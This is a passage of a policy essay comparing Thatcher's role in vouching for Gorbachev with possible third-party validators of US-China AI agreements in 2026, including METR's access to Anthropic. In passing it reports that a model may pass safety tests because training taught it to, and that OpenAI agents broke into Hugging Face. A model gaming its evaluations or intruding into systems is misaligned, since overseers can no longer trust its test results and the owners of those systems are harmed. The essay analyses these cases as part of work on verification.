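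Yarhi-Milo's account of Reagan's second term never mentions Thatcher. This is only weak evidence that Thatcher had no effect, because Yarhi-Milo was not testing the influence of allies. It is still some evidence, since in the same research Yarhi-Milo found that Henderson influenced Chamberlain.

Thatcher could also have influenced Reagan in a way that this research would miss. If leaders' expectations affect what they see, she may have led Reagan to expect a man who listened, so that he judged Gorbachev's manner at Geneva more generously and then credited his own instincts for that judgment. This is plausible but almost impossible to check. According to Savranskaya, Reagan was already confident that he could persuade a Soviet leader if he could get one alone in a room, so he would have gone to Geneva hopeful anyway.

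### Another report from London

John Browne's impressions of Gorbachev reached the White House, as Thatcher's did. Browne, a Conservative member of Parliament, had helped to escort Gorbachev around London in December 1984. In May 1985 he wrote a nineteen-page paper on whether Gorbachev was "a Kennedy in the Kremlin". Browne had asked him why Moscow financed terrorism in Latin America. Gorbachev started hitting Browne on the shoulder before the interpreter had translated the question, then asked whether the American colonists who fought Britain were terrorists or freedom fighters. A moment later he tapped Browne softly on the wrist and assured him that Moscow was totally opposed to individual terrorists.

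Browne agreed with Thatcher that she could do business with Gorbachev. In a postscript that July, he also warned that Soviet foreign policy would look increasingly reasonable while its "strategic goals remain unchanged".

Ralph Straus sent the paper to Matlock and asked him to forward it to Reagan. Straus was a founding member of the Committee on the Present Danger, an American group that campaigned for a harder line on Moscow. Matlock promised him only that McFarlane would see the paper. In his covering note of 30 September 1985, Matlock wrote that Browne's comments "essentially confirm the general perception" of Gorbachev as a dynamic leader. He thought Browne had gone "a bit overboard" in comparing Gorbachev to Kennedy.

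So by the autumn of 1985 much of what Thatcher had reported was conventional wisdom in Washington, and she may have helped to make it so. But Browne had watched Gorbachev on different occasions and noticed many of the same things, which suggests that American officials would soon have learned them from someone else. His paper is not fully independent confirmation, because he had heard Thatcher's verdict before he wrote it.

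### The people she did not move

Weinberger had no obvious reason to distrust Thatcher. He had been one of Britain's strongest supporters in Washington during the Falklands war. Yet nothing she said about Gorbachev, and nothing Gorbachev did, changed his mind. In 2002 he still called Gorbachev "a committed Communist".

Thatcher had told Reagan the same thing in 1984. She and Weinberger agreed that Gorbachev was a believer, but she thought the West could negotiate with a believer, while Weinberger thought Gorbachev's beliefs settled the question of his aims. More evidence about Gorbachev's character could not have resolved that disagreement. Yarhi-Milo also notes that Weinberger may have stayed suspicious because he spent much less time with Soviet leaders than Reagan and Shultz did. If so, a trusted friend's account should have made up for some of what he had missed, but it evidently did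 not.

The intelligence agencies were almost as hard to persuade. In their estimates, they treated Gorbachev's arms proposals as propaganda, and through 1988 they continued to describe his initiatives as tactical. In an estimate published five days after the Berlin Wall opened, they still warned that the Warsaw Pact might launch an unprovoked attack on Western Europe. Analysts who inferred Moscow's aims from its tanks and missiles gave little weight to Thatcher's impression of Gorbachev. Shultz had little confidence in the agencies' reports on the Soviet Union and clashed repeatedly with Gates over them.

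We cannot tell from this comparison whether officials were swayed by their trust in Thatcher or by their own dealings with Gorbachev. Reagan trusted Thatcher most and changed his mind, but he also met Gorbachev at four summits. The officials closest to Thatcher's view were also the ones who knew Gorbachev best.

### Changing a belief or giving cover

An ally can change what an official does without changing what he thinks. Suppose an official puts the probability that Gorbachev is sincere at 0.55. Cooperating would gain him 2 units if Gorbachev is sincere and lose him 3 if he is not, and 1 of those 3 is blame from his own side for being soft. He needs a probability above 0.6 to cooperate, so he refuses.

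Now suppose a famous anti-communist also supports cooperation, so nobody can call the official soft for agreeing with her. His possible loss falls to 2, and the probability he needs falls to 2/4, or 0.5. He still puts the chance at 0.55, but that is now enough for him to go ahead. Political cover of this kind helps an official who is nearly convinced, but it would not have helped Weinberger, who was far below the threshold.

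The clearest example from these years is the Camp David statement on SDI, which gave Shultz room to discuss missile defence in Geneva, though it changed nobody's mind on the subject. Shultz needed that room more than he needed help persuading Reagan. When Weinberger's obstruction made Shultz consider resigning, Reagan wrote in his diary, as quoted by Brookings, "Actually, George is carrying out my policy."

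There are good reasons not to overstate the importance of the allies' support as political cover. Reagan already had plenty of cover because, as Basha i Novosejt notes, his reputation as an arch-conservative gave him room to manoeuvre. Powell had asked the White House not to circulate Thatcher's written impressions widely, so Shultz could hardly have used them against the Pentagon. A record of Shultz winning a dispute by quoting her on Gorbachev would make the argument for cover much stronger.

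Even so, the evidence better supports the view that Thatcher gave Reagan political cover than the view that she changed his beliefs. He chose dialogue before she vouched for Gorbachev, and he changed his view of Soviet aims long afterwards, for reasons he explained and which mostly did not involve her. Without her, he would very probably still have invited Gorbachev in March 1985, met him that November and signed the INF treaty once Moscow accepted its terms. He might have gone to Geneva a little less hopeful, and Shultz would have had one fewer conservative on his side.

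Allied advice, such as Mitterrand's in July 1989, could influence Bush more than Reagan because Bush, unlike Reagan, did not initially want a meeting with Gorbachev.

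## Who could vouch between the United States and China on AI

By late November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had met three times in 2026, so neither needed an ally's first impression of the other, as Reagan had needed one of Gorbachev in 1984. A third party would have the most to add about AI laboratories, because neither president could see inside the other country's, and both governments relied on companies to tell them what was happening in their own.

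### What the two governments agreed

People were already arguing about whether to slow AI development when Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit in September. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, had called for stricter regulation of the most advanced systems, which he thought would require cooperation with China, though he also wanted to stop China from becoming the dominant AI power. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that Trump dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while the Chinese leadership called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" to help America. Anyone who vouches for a warning about AI can expect each capital to suspect them of helping the other.

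The two governments still announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews quotes both official texts, which nearly match. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and scheduled the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese State Council called them an "AI Dialogue" and scheduled it "in November 2026". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", which Trump prefers, though the Chinese text doesn't use it.

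The incident channel will carry messages between Washington and Beijing. Suppose an American company loses control of a model, and Washington tells Beijing that the company has contained it. The message may arrive within minutes, but Beijing must still decide whether to believe it. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, note that the September summit produced no formal agreement on AI. Regular talks would give each side some record of the other's honesty before it had to judge such a message.

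Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug, but no settlement of the disputes over AI chips and export controls. The two presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026), which adds that Washington had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting. *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) reports that they took different positions on international rules the same day.

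The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described a more specific agreement on military AI. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes him as saying that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Bessent added that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". These promises differ, since a drone that chose its own target in a small skirmish would break the first but perhaps not the second. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

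The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that at the White House in September, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs. The two leaders later reached a narrower agreement that military AI decisions should involve humans, which Bessent described to CNBC after returning from Shenzhen, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If Washington asked a third party today whether China was keeping its promise on military AI, the third party would first need to know which promise Washington meant.

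### Which claims need a validator

Outsiders could check some of the promises the United States and China might make about AI, but they would have to take others largely on trust.

| A government's claim | What outsiders could check | What they would have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| We are pacing AI development | Chips, electricity use and work at declared data centres | Whether it has secret sites, or plans to race ahead later |
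| We test our models for dangers | Test records, and repeat tests of the same model | Whether testers saw the strongest model, and whether a bad result would stop its use |
| People control our weapons | Published rules, and any systems shown to visitors | How the software would behave in a war |
| We will report serious incidents | Very little until one happens | Whether officials would admit an embarrassing failure |

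Pacing is the easiest of these to check, because training an advanced model takes large numbers of chips and a lot of electricity. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) find that many of the ideal technical tools for checking are not yet feasible, but argue that physical access, such as inspections of data centres, can often substitute for them. A government willing to admit inspectors would therefore not have to wait for better technology.

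*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of verification, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. Several weak layers can make a strong system if they fail for different reasons. If each layer had a 30 per cent chance of detecting a secret training run, and the layers failed independently, a cheat would get past all six only 12 per cent of the time. But if one corrupt official could switch off four of them, the cheat would get past the remaining two about half the time.

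Human control of weapons is much harder to check. A visitor might watch an officer approve every strike in an exercise, but a software update could later remove the approval step. Washington would then have to rely on its judgment of Chinese commanders and political leaders, much as it had to judge Gorbachev before he had given up anything important.

A government could truthfully say that its companies had tested their models, and its rival would still learn little about whether the models were safe. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not make structured safety claims that others can cleanly confirm or refute. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and a model may do well on a safety test because its training taught it to pass such tests.

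### Governments that might do it

Washington and Beijing could rely on different validators, since each needs someone who knows what the other's leaders and laboratories are doing. Many of the obvious candidates are friends of one government and know that side best, which makes them less useful to that government even though it trusts them more.

Britain invited China to the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and China signed the closing declaration. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested leading American models before their release, so British officials know things about American AI that Beijing would like to know. But Britain is a close American ally, so Beijing would expect it to speak well of American intentions. Washington would more readily believe a British report about China, but the institute would need similar access to Chinese companies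 before it had much to report.

France may be slightly more credible in Beijing. China signed the closing statement of the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, while the United States and Britain did not. But France also has an AI company, Mistral, which would catch up more easily if both superpowers slowed down. That gives France a reason to tell each side that the other is sincere, even when France has doubts. Under Kydd's model, both sides should be wary of such an adviser unless France would also suffer badly if one of them cheated.

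Singapore and Switzerland have mostly acted as hosts. American and Chinese officials held their first government talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. In 2025 Singapore brought together researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere to draw up a shared list of research priorities for AI safety. These meetings needed the goodwill of both governments, but hosting them did not let Singapore or Switzerland see what AI laboratories were doing. Singapore also trades heavily with both powers and would harm its own interests by publicly accusing either of lying. Its private opinion would be more useful than its public one, provided that both governments trusted Singapore not to leak it.

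The United Arab Emirates has dealt with both countries' technology industries. Its leading AI company, G42, used Chinese equipment before agreeing to remove it, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024. The country now depends on American permission to buy advanced chips, so Beijing would have reason to doubt its independence. The UAE could be more useful on a narrow question, such as what a foreign company was running in a data centre in the UAE, because its own inspectors could visit the site.

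No American ally has the access in Beijing that Thatcher had in Moscow. This matters less than it would have in 1984, because Trump can question Xi himself. An ally could help him more by providing a reliable account of a Chinese AI laboratory, which would be new to him, than by adding to the many impressions he already has of Xi's manner.

Some allies also help restrict China's access to technology. The Netherlands and Japan, for example, limit exports of the machines that make advanced chips. This could make them more credible in Washington. A government that had given up sales to restrain China would be in something like the hawk's position, and American officials would have more reason to believe it if it said that China was keeping an AI agreement.

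Those governments could lose their access to Chinese laboratories because of the same restrictions. But leaders sometimes court their opponents, as Gorbachev courted Thatcher because she could reach Reagan. Beijing might similarly give access to an American ally that enforced export controls if it believed that Washington listened to that ally. It would have much less reason to give access to an ally that could neither influence nor explain American policy.

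### Scientists who already talk to each other

Scientists have some advantages over governments. Many know their foreign colleagues' work well enough to notice an evasive answer, and they can lose their reputations by vouching for something false. But most know more about AI systems than about what governments intend to do with them.

The *International AI Safety Report* is the broadest of the scientific efforts. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and thirty countries, including the United States and China, nominated advisers for the first full edition in January 2025. It reviews research on what advanced AI can do and how it might cause harm, which could help two governments that distrust each other agree that a danger is real. But its writers rely largely on published evidence and do not inspect laboratories, so they could not tell Washington whether China was secretly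 training a model it had promised not to train.

Senior Western and Chinese researchers have also met in smaller groups since October 2023, in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Participants have included Bengio and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on several red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval. Of all these efforts, the dialogues most resemble Thatcher's afternoon at Chequers, because participants can press each other on unexpected questions for several hours.

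These conversations could give an American scientist good reason to believe that a Chinese colleague was sincere, but not that the Chinese government was. The colleague might have no influence over policy and no knowledge of military projects. He might also be unable to report bad news safely, in which case the American could infer almost nothing from his silence about a broken promise.

The United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Its forty members serve in a personal capacity. The United States voted against their appointment in February 2026, which is a poor start for a body that would need Washington's trust. Like the *International AI Safety Report*, the panel assesses scientific evidence and has no right to enter laboratories. It could help define what counts as a dangerous capability, and a more specialised body could then test for it.

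### Safety institutes and evaluators

Several governments have set up institutes to test AI models. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025. It didn't need China's help because anyone can download DeepSeek's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The institute can inform Washington about China, but because it belongs to the American government, Beijing would treat its reports on American companies much as it treats other official statements from Washington.

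Observers also can't use published weights to learn about stronger models that a company has kept to itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says that AI companies have internal models more powerful than their public ones, and that observers can see progress speeding up only if they count those models. If a country's companies stopped releasing their best models, the country could appear to be keeping a promise to slow down.

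METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has had deeper access to American companies. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, all American, as past partners. It also works with the British institute, helps the European Union's AI Office, and belongs to a consortium run by an American government agency. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, four of the companies let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR gave each company a private report, and the company then had a say in which non-public evidence METR published.

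METR therefore has better access to American laboratories than any foreign government is likely to get soon. Its natural role between the two countries would be to tell Beijing about those laboratories, which is awkward for an American organisation whose official partners are all Western.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Three pieces of work that METR published within about two months show how much the terms of access can vary, even at a single company.

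| Published in 2026 | What METR could use | Anthropic's rights over the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September: test of Claude Mythos 5.1 before release | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview and ten working days with the model | To review and edit it |
| 20 October: review of a report on misalignment | Anthropic's internal risk report | To redact it or veto publication |
| 5 November: study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | Extensive internal data and about fifteen interviews | To redact non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had done so |

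METR did the September test under an unpaid agreement. The October review relied solely on the internal report, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic redacted nothing in the review, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But a reader who knew that Anthropic could have blocked the review would have learned less from a favourable one.

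Anthropic had by then started to give METR deeper access. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company cannot publish all safety-relevant information because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people, so it lets outsiders see the information and report their conclusions. The update adds that evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not hold shares in the company they assess.

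According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people to the November study, and they worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. METR saw data that a foreign visitor could not expect to learn from a tour and a dinner, including the computing power used in training, the results of unreleased models, and forecasts for a future one.

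METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. This matters for any agreement to slow down, because a company whose models help build their successors might speed up without buying more chips.

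The evidence METR could publish was weaker than its conclusion. On an index that combines many benchmark results, Anthropic's scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores might have understated its models' abilities, or its competitors might have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks.

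*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader who saw everything might not have reached the same view.

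The study did find a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote privately. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company publicly said AI was speeding up its research substantially, but by a factor of less than two. The private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both versions could be honest, but the public one would have been more reassuring to an outsider.

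METR also disagreed with Anthropic about how to interpret the numbers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), it accepted that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading the November study. She wrote, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

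### What the study would be worth in Beijing

Of the five conditions for a useful validator, METR does well on access and competence. It also has a reputation to protect and has been willing to criticise Anthropic. In May, METR reviewed an earlier risk report from the company and thought the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak survey of staff.

METR's independence is more doubtful. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it works in a research centre that also hosts some of the companies' staff. Gyges argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors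 when it dislikes their findings.

Gyges wrote this seven weeks before METR published the November study. The study gives some grounds for a kinder view, since METR contradicted Anthropic's public account. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, and people are usually more credible when they report something they did not expect. A validator also needs less authority than a regulator, because if Anthropic threw METR out and METR was free to say so, that would itself be a warning.

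An official in Beijing could still be suspicious of METR's finding. It contradicted Anthropic's August report, but it supported what Amodei had been arguing since September, that AI was increasingly building its own successors and that companies should slow down. Chinese leaders had already called those warnings a tactic. An official who agreed with them might see an American evaluator who confirmed the warnings after eleven weeks at Amodei's company as part of the same tactic.

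The redactions make this suspicion hard to answer. Anthropic removed the evidence that might speed up other developers, including its Chinese competitors, so it likely most wants to withhold the evidence that would best convince Beijing. Soviet and American inspectors had an easier task under the INF treaty, because watching a crew destroy a missile did not teach them how to build a better one.

Secrecy also lets companies choose which evaluations the public sees. Suppose 20 of 100 companies are keeping a promise to slow down. As with the hawk, an evaluator approves 80 per cent of the honest ones and 10 per cent of the cheats. After one approval, the chance that a company is honest is 0.67. Now suppose every company secretly hires three such evaluators, whose mistakes are unrelated, and publishes only a favourable report. Almost all 20 honest companies would get at least one approval, but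 so would about 22 of the 80 cheats. A reader who saw one favourable report should put the chance of honesty at only 0.48.

A simple rule would prevent this by requiring every company to announce each evaluation before it began and allowing evaluators to say whether the company had suppressed anything. A missing report would then count against the company. METR's right to disclose redactions partly meets this requirement, because it lets Beijing know that some evidence has been withheld, even though Beijing still can't see that evidence.

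### Companies' secrets and changing software

The Soviet government knew how many missiles it had in the 1980s, but governments today may not know what their AI companies are doing. A president could sincerely promise to slow development and be wrong about whether it was happening, and a third party who knew only the president would repeat the mistake. Anyone vouching for a government on AI has to know the companies as well as the government, and judge separately whether the government means what it says and whether it can make the companies comply.

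One option is to put evaluators inside both countries' leading AI companies. According to Anthropic, American companies have signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. If China required the same of its companies, Chinese and American evaluators could compare methods without exchanging secrets, and experts from a country such as Singapore might observe both teams. Beijing could give more weight to METR's conclusions if a scientist it trusted had seen the unredacted evidence, even if that scientist could report only whether METR had described it fairly.

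This would require much courage from the companies, because a scientist who has seen how a competitor trains its models cannot forget it, and either government might press him to reveal it. The arrangement would therefore suit narrow questions better than a general tour. For example, an observer might confirm that a training run had stopped without learning how the company had designed the model.

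METR's methods would also need to be tougher before rivals could rely on them. In 2025 METR praised the openness of an earlier Anthropic review, but warned that the review's practices would not hold up against a company trying to game them. Anthropic had invited METR in and had reasons to want a credible report. A state cheating on an arms agreement would choose which staff the evaluators met and prepare the data in advance.

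Software also changes quickly. A company can retrain a model, connect it to new tools or start using it for research within days, whereas a missile destroyed in front of inspectors stays destroyed. METR published its review of Anthropic's mid-July models on 5 November, almost four months later, and by then it had already tested a newer one. If Washington had been waiting for that review before making a decision, it would have received an assessment of models that were no longer the newest.

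Evaluators can reduce the delay by staying at the company, as METR now does at Anthropic. They can also vouch for how the company makes decisions, such as whether it tests every model before staff can use it, because these rules should change less often than the models. Their assurances should still have an expiry date. Thatcher could reasonably repeat in March what she had thought of Gorbachev in December, but an evaluator who repeated a judgment of an AI company after that long might be describing a system no longer in use.

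### Checking without taking anyone's word

Some researchers would rather have the two powers check on each other directly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, has the United States and China each run their own verification effort, supported by a joint technical body that may not filter or withhold information from either. Each government's own analysts could examine the evidence, so neither would have to trust a third party's summary.

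The draft borrows from Cold War agreements. The superpowers promised in the ABM Treaty not to interfere with each other's "national technical means", chiefly satellites and other remote sensing, and the INF Treaty had similar language. Satellites might find a large data centre by its buildings and power supply, but they could not show whether the chips inside were training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. The United States and China would therefore also need inspectors, monitoring devices or people willing to talk.

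States could still help even a strong international inspectorate. According to the draft treaty, the International Atomic Energy Agency has benefited from satellite images and documents supplied by its members, as with Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment. An ally could do the same on AI. If Japanese intelligence found a hidden data centre in China, its photographs would help Washington more than its opinion of Xi. The same would be true for Beijing if a country it trusted found a secret American site.

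Direct checking is better than vouching wherever it is possible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes how, without such checking, American lobbyists appear to have turned back a push for regulation by arguing that strict safety rules would give AI leadership to China. Washington has also restricted exports of advanced chips to more than a dozen countries, which hurts harmless users as well as military ones. Both policies would be harder to defend if each power could see what the other was doing.

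Until then, the new incident channel would be a sensible place to try using a third party. METR has already investigated how OpenAI's agents behaved when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If a similar incident crossed a border, Washington could send Beijing an outside evaluator's findings along with its own account, and Beijing could do the same after an incident in China. The evaluators would examine logs and answer a limited question, and either government might later find out whether the evaluators had been right.
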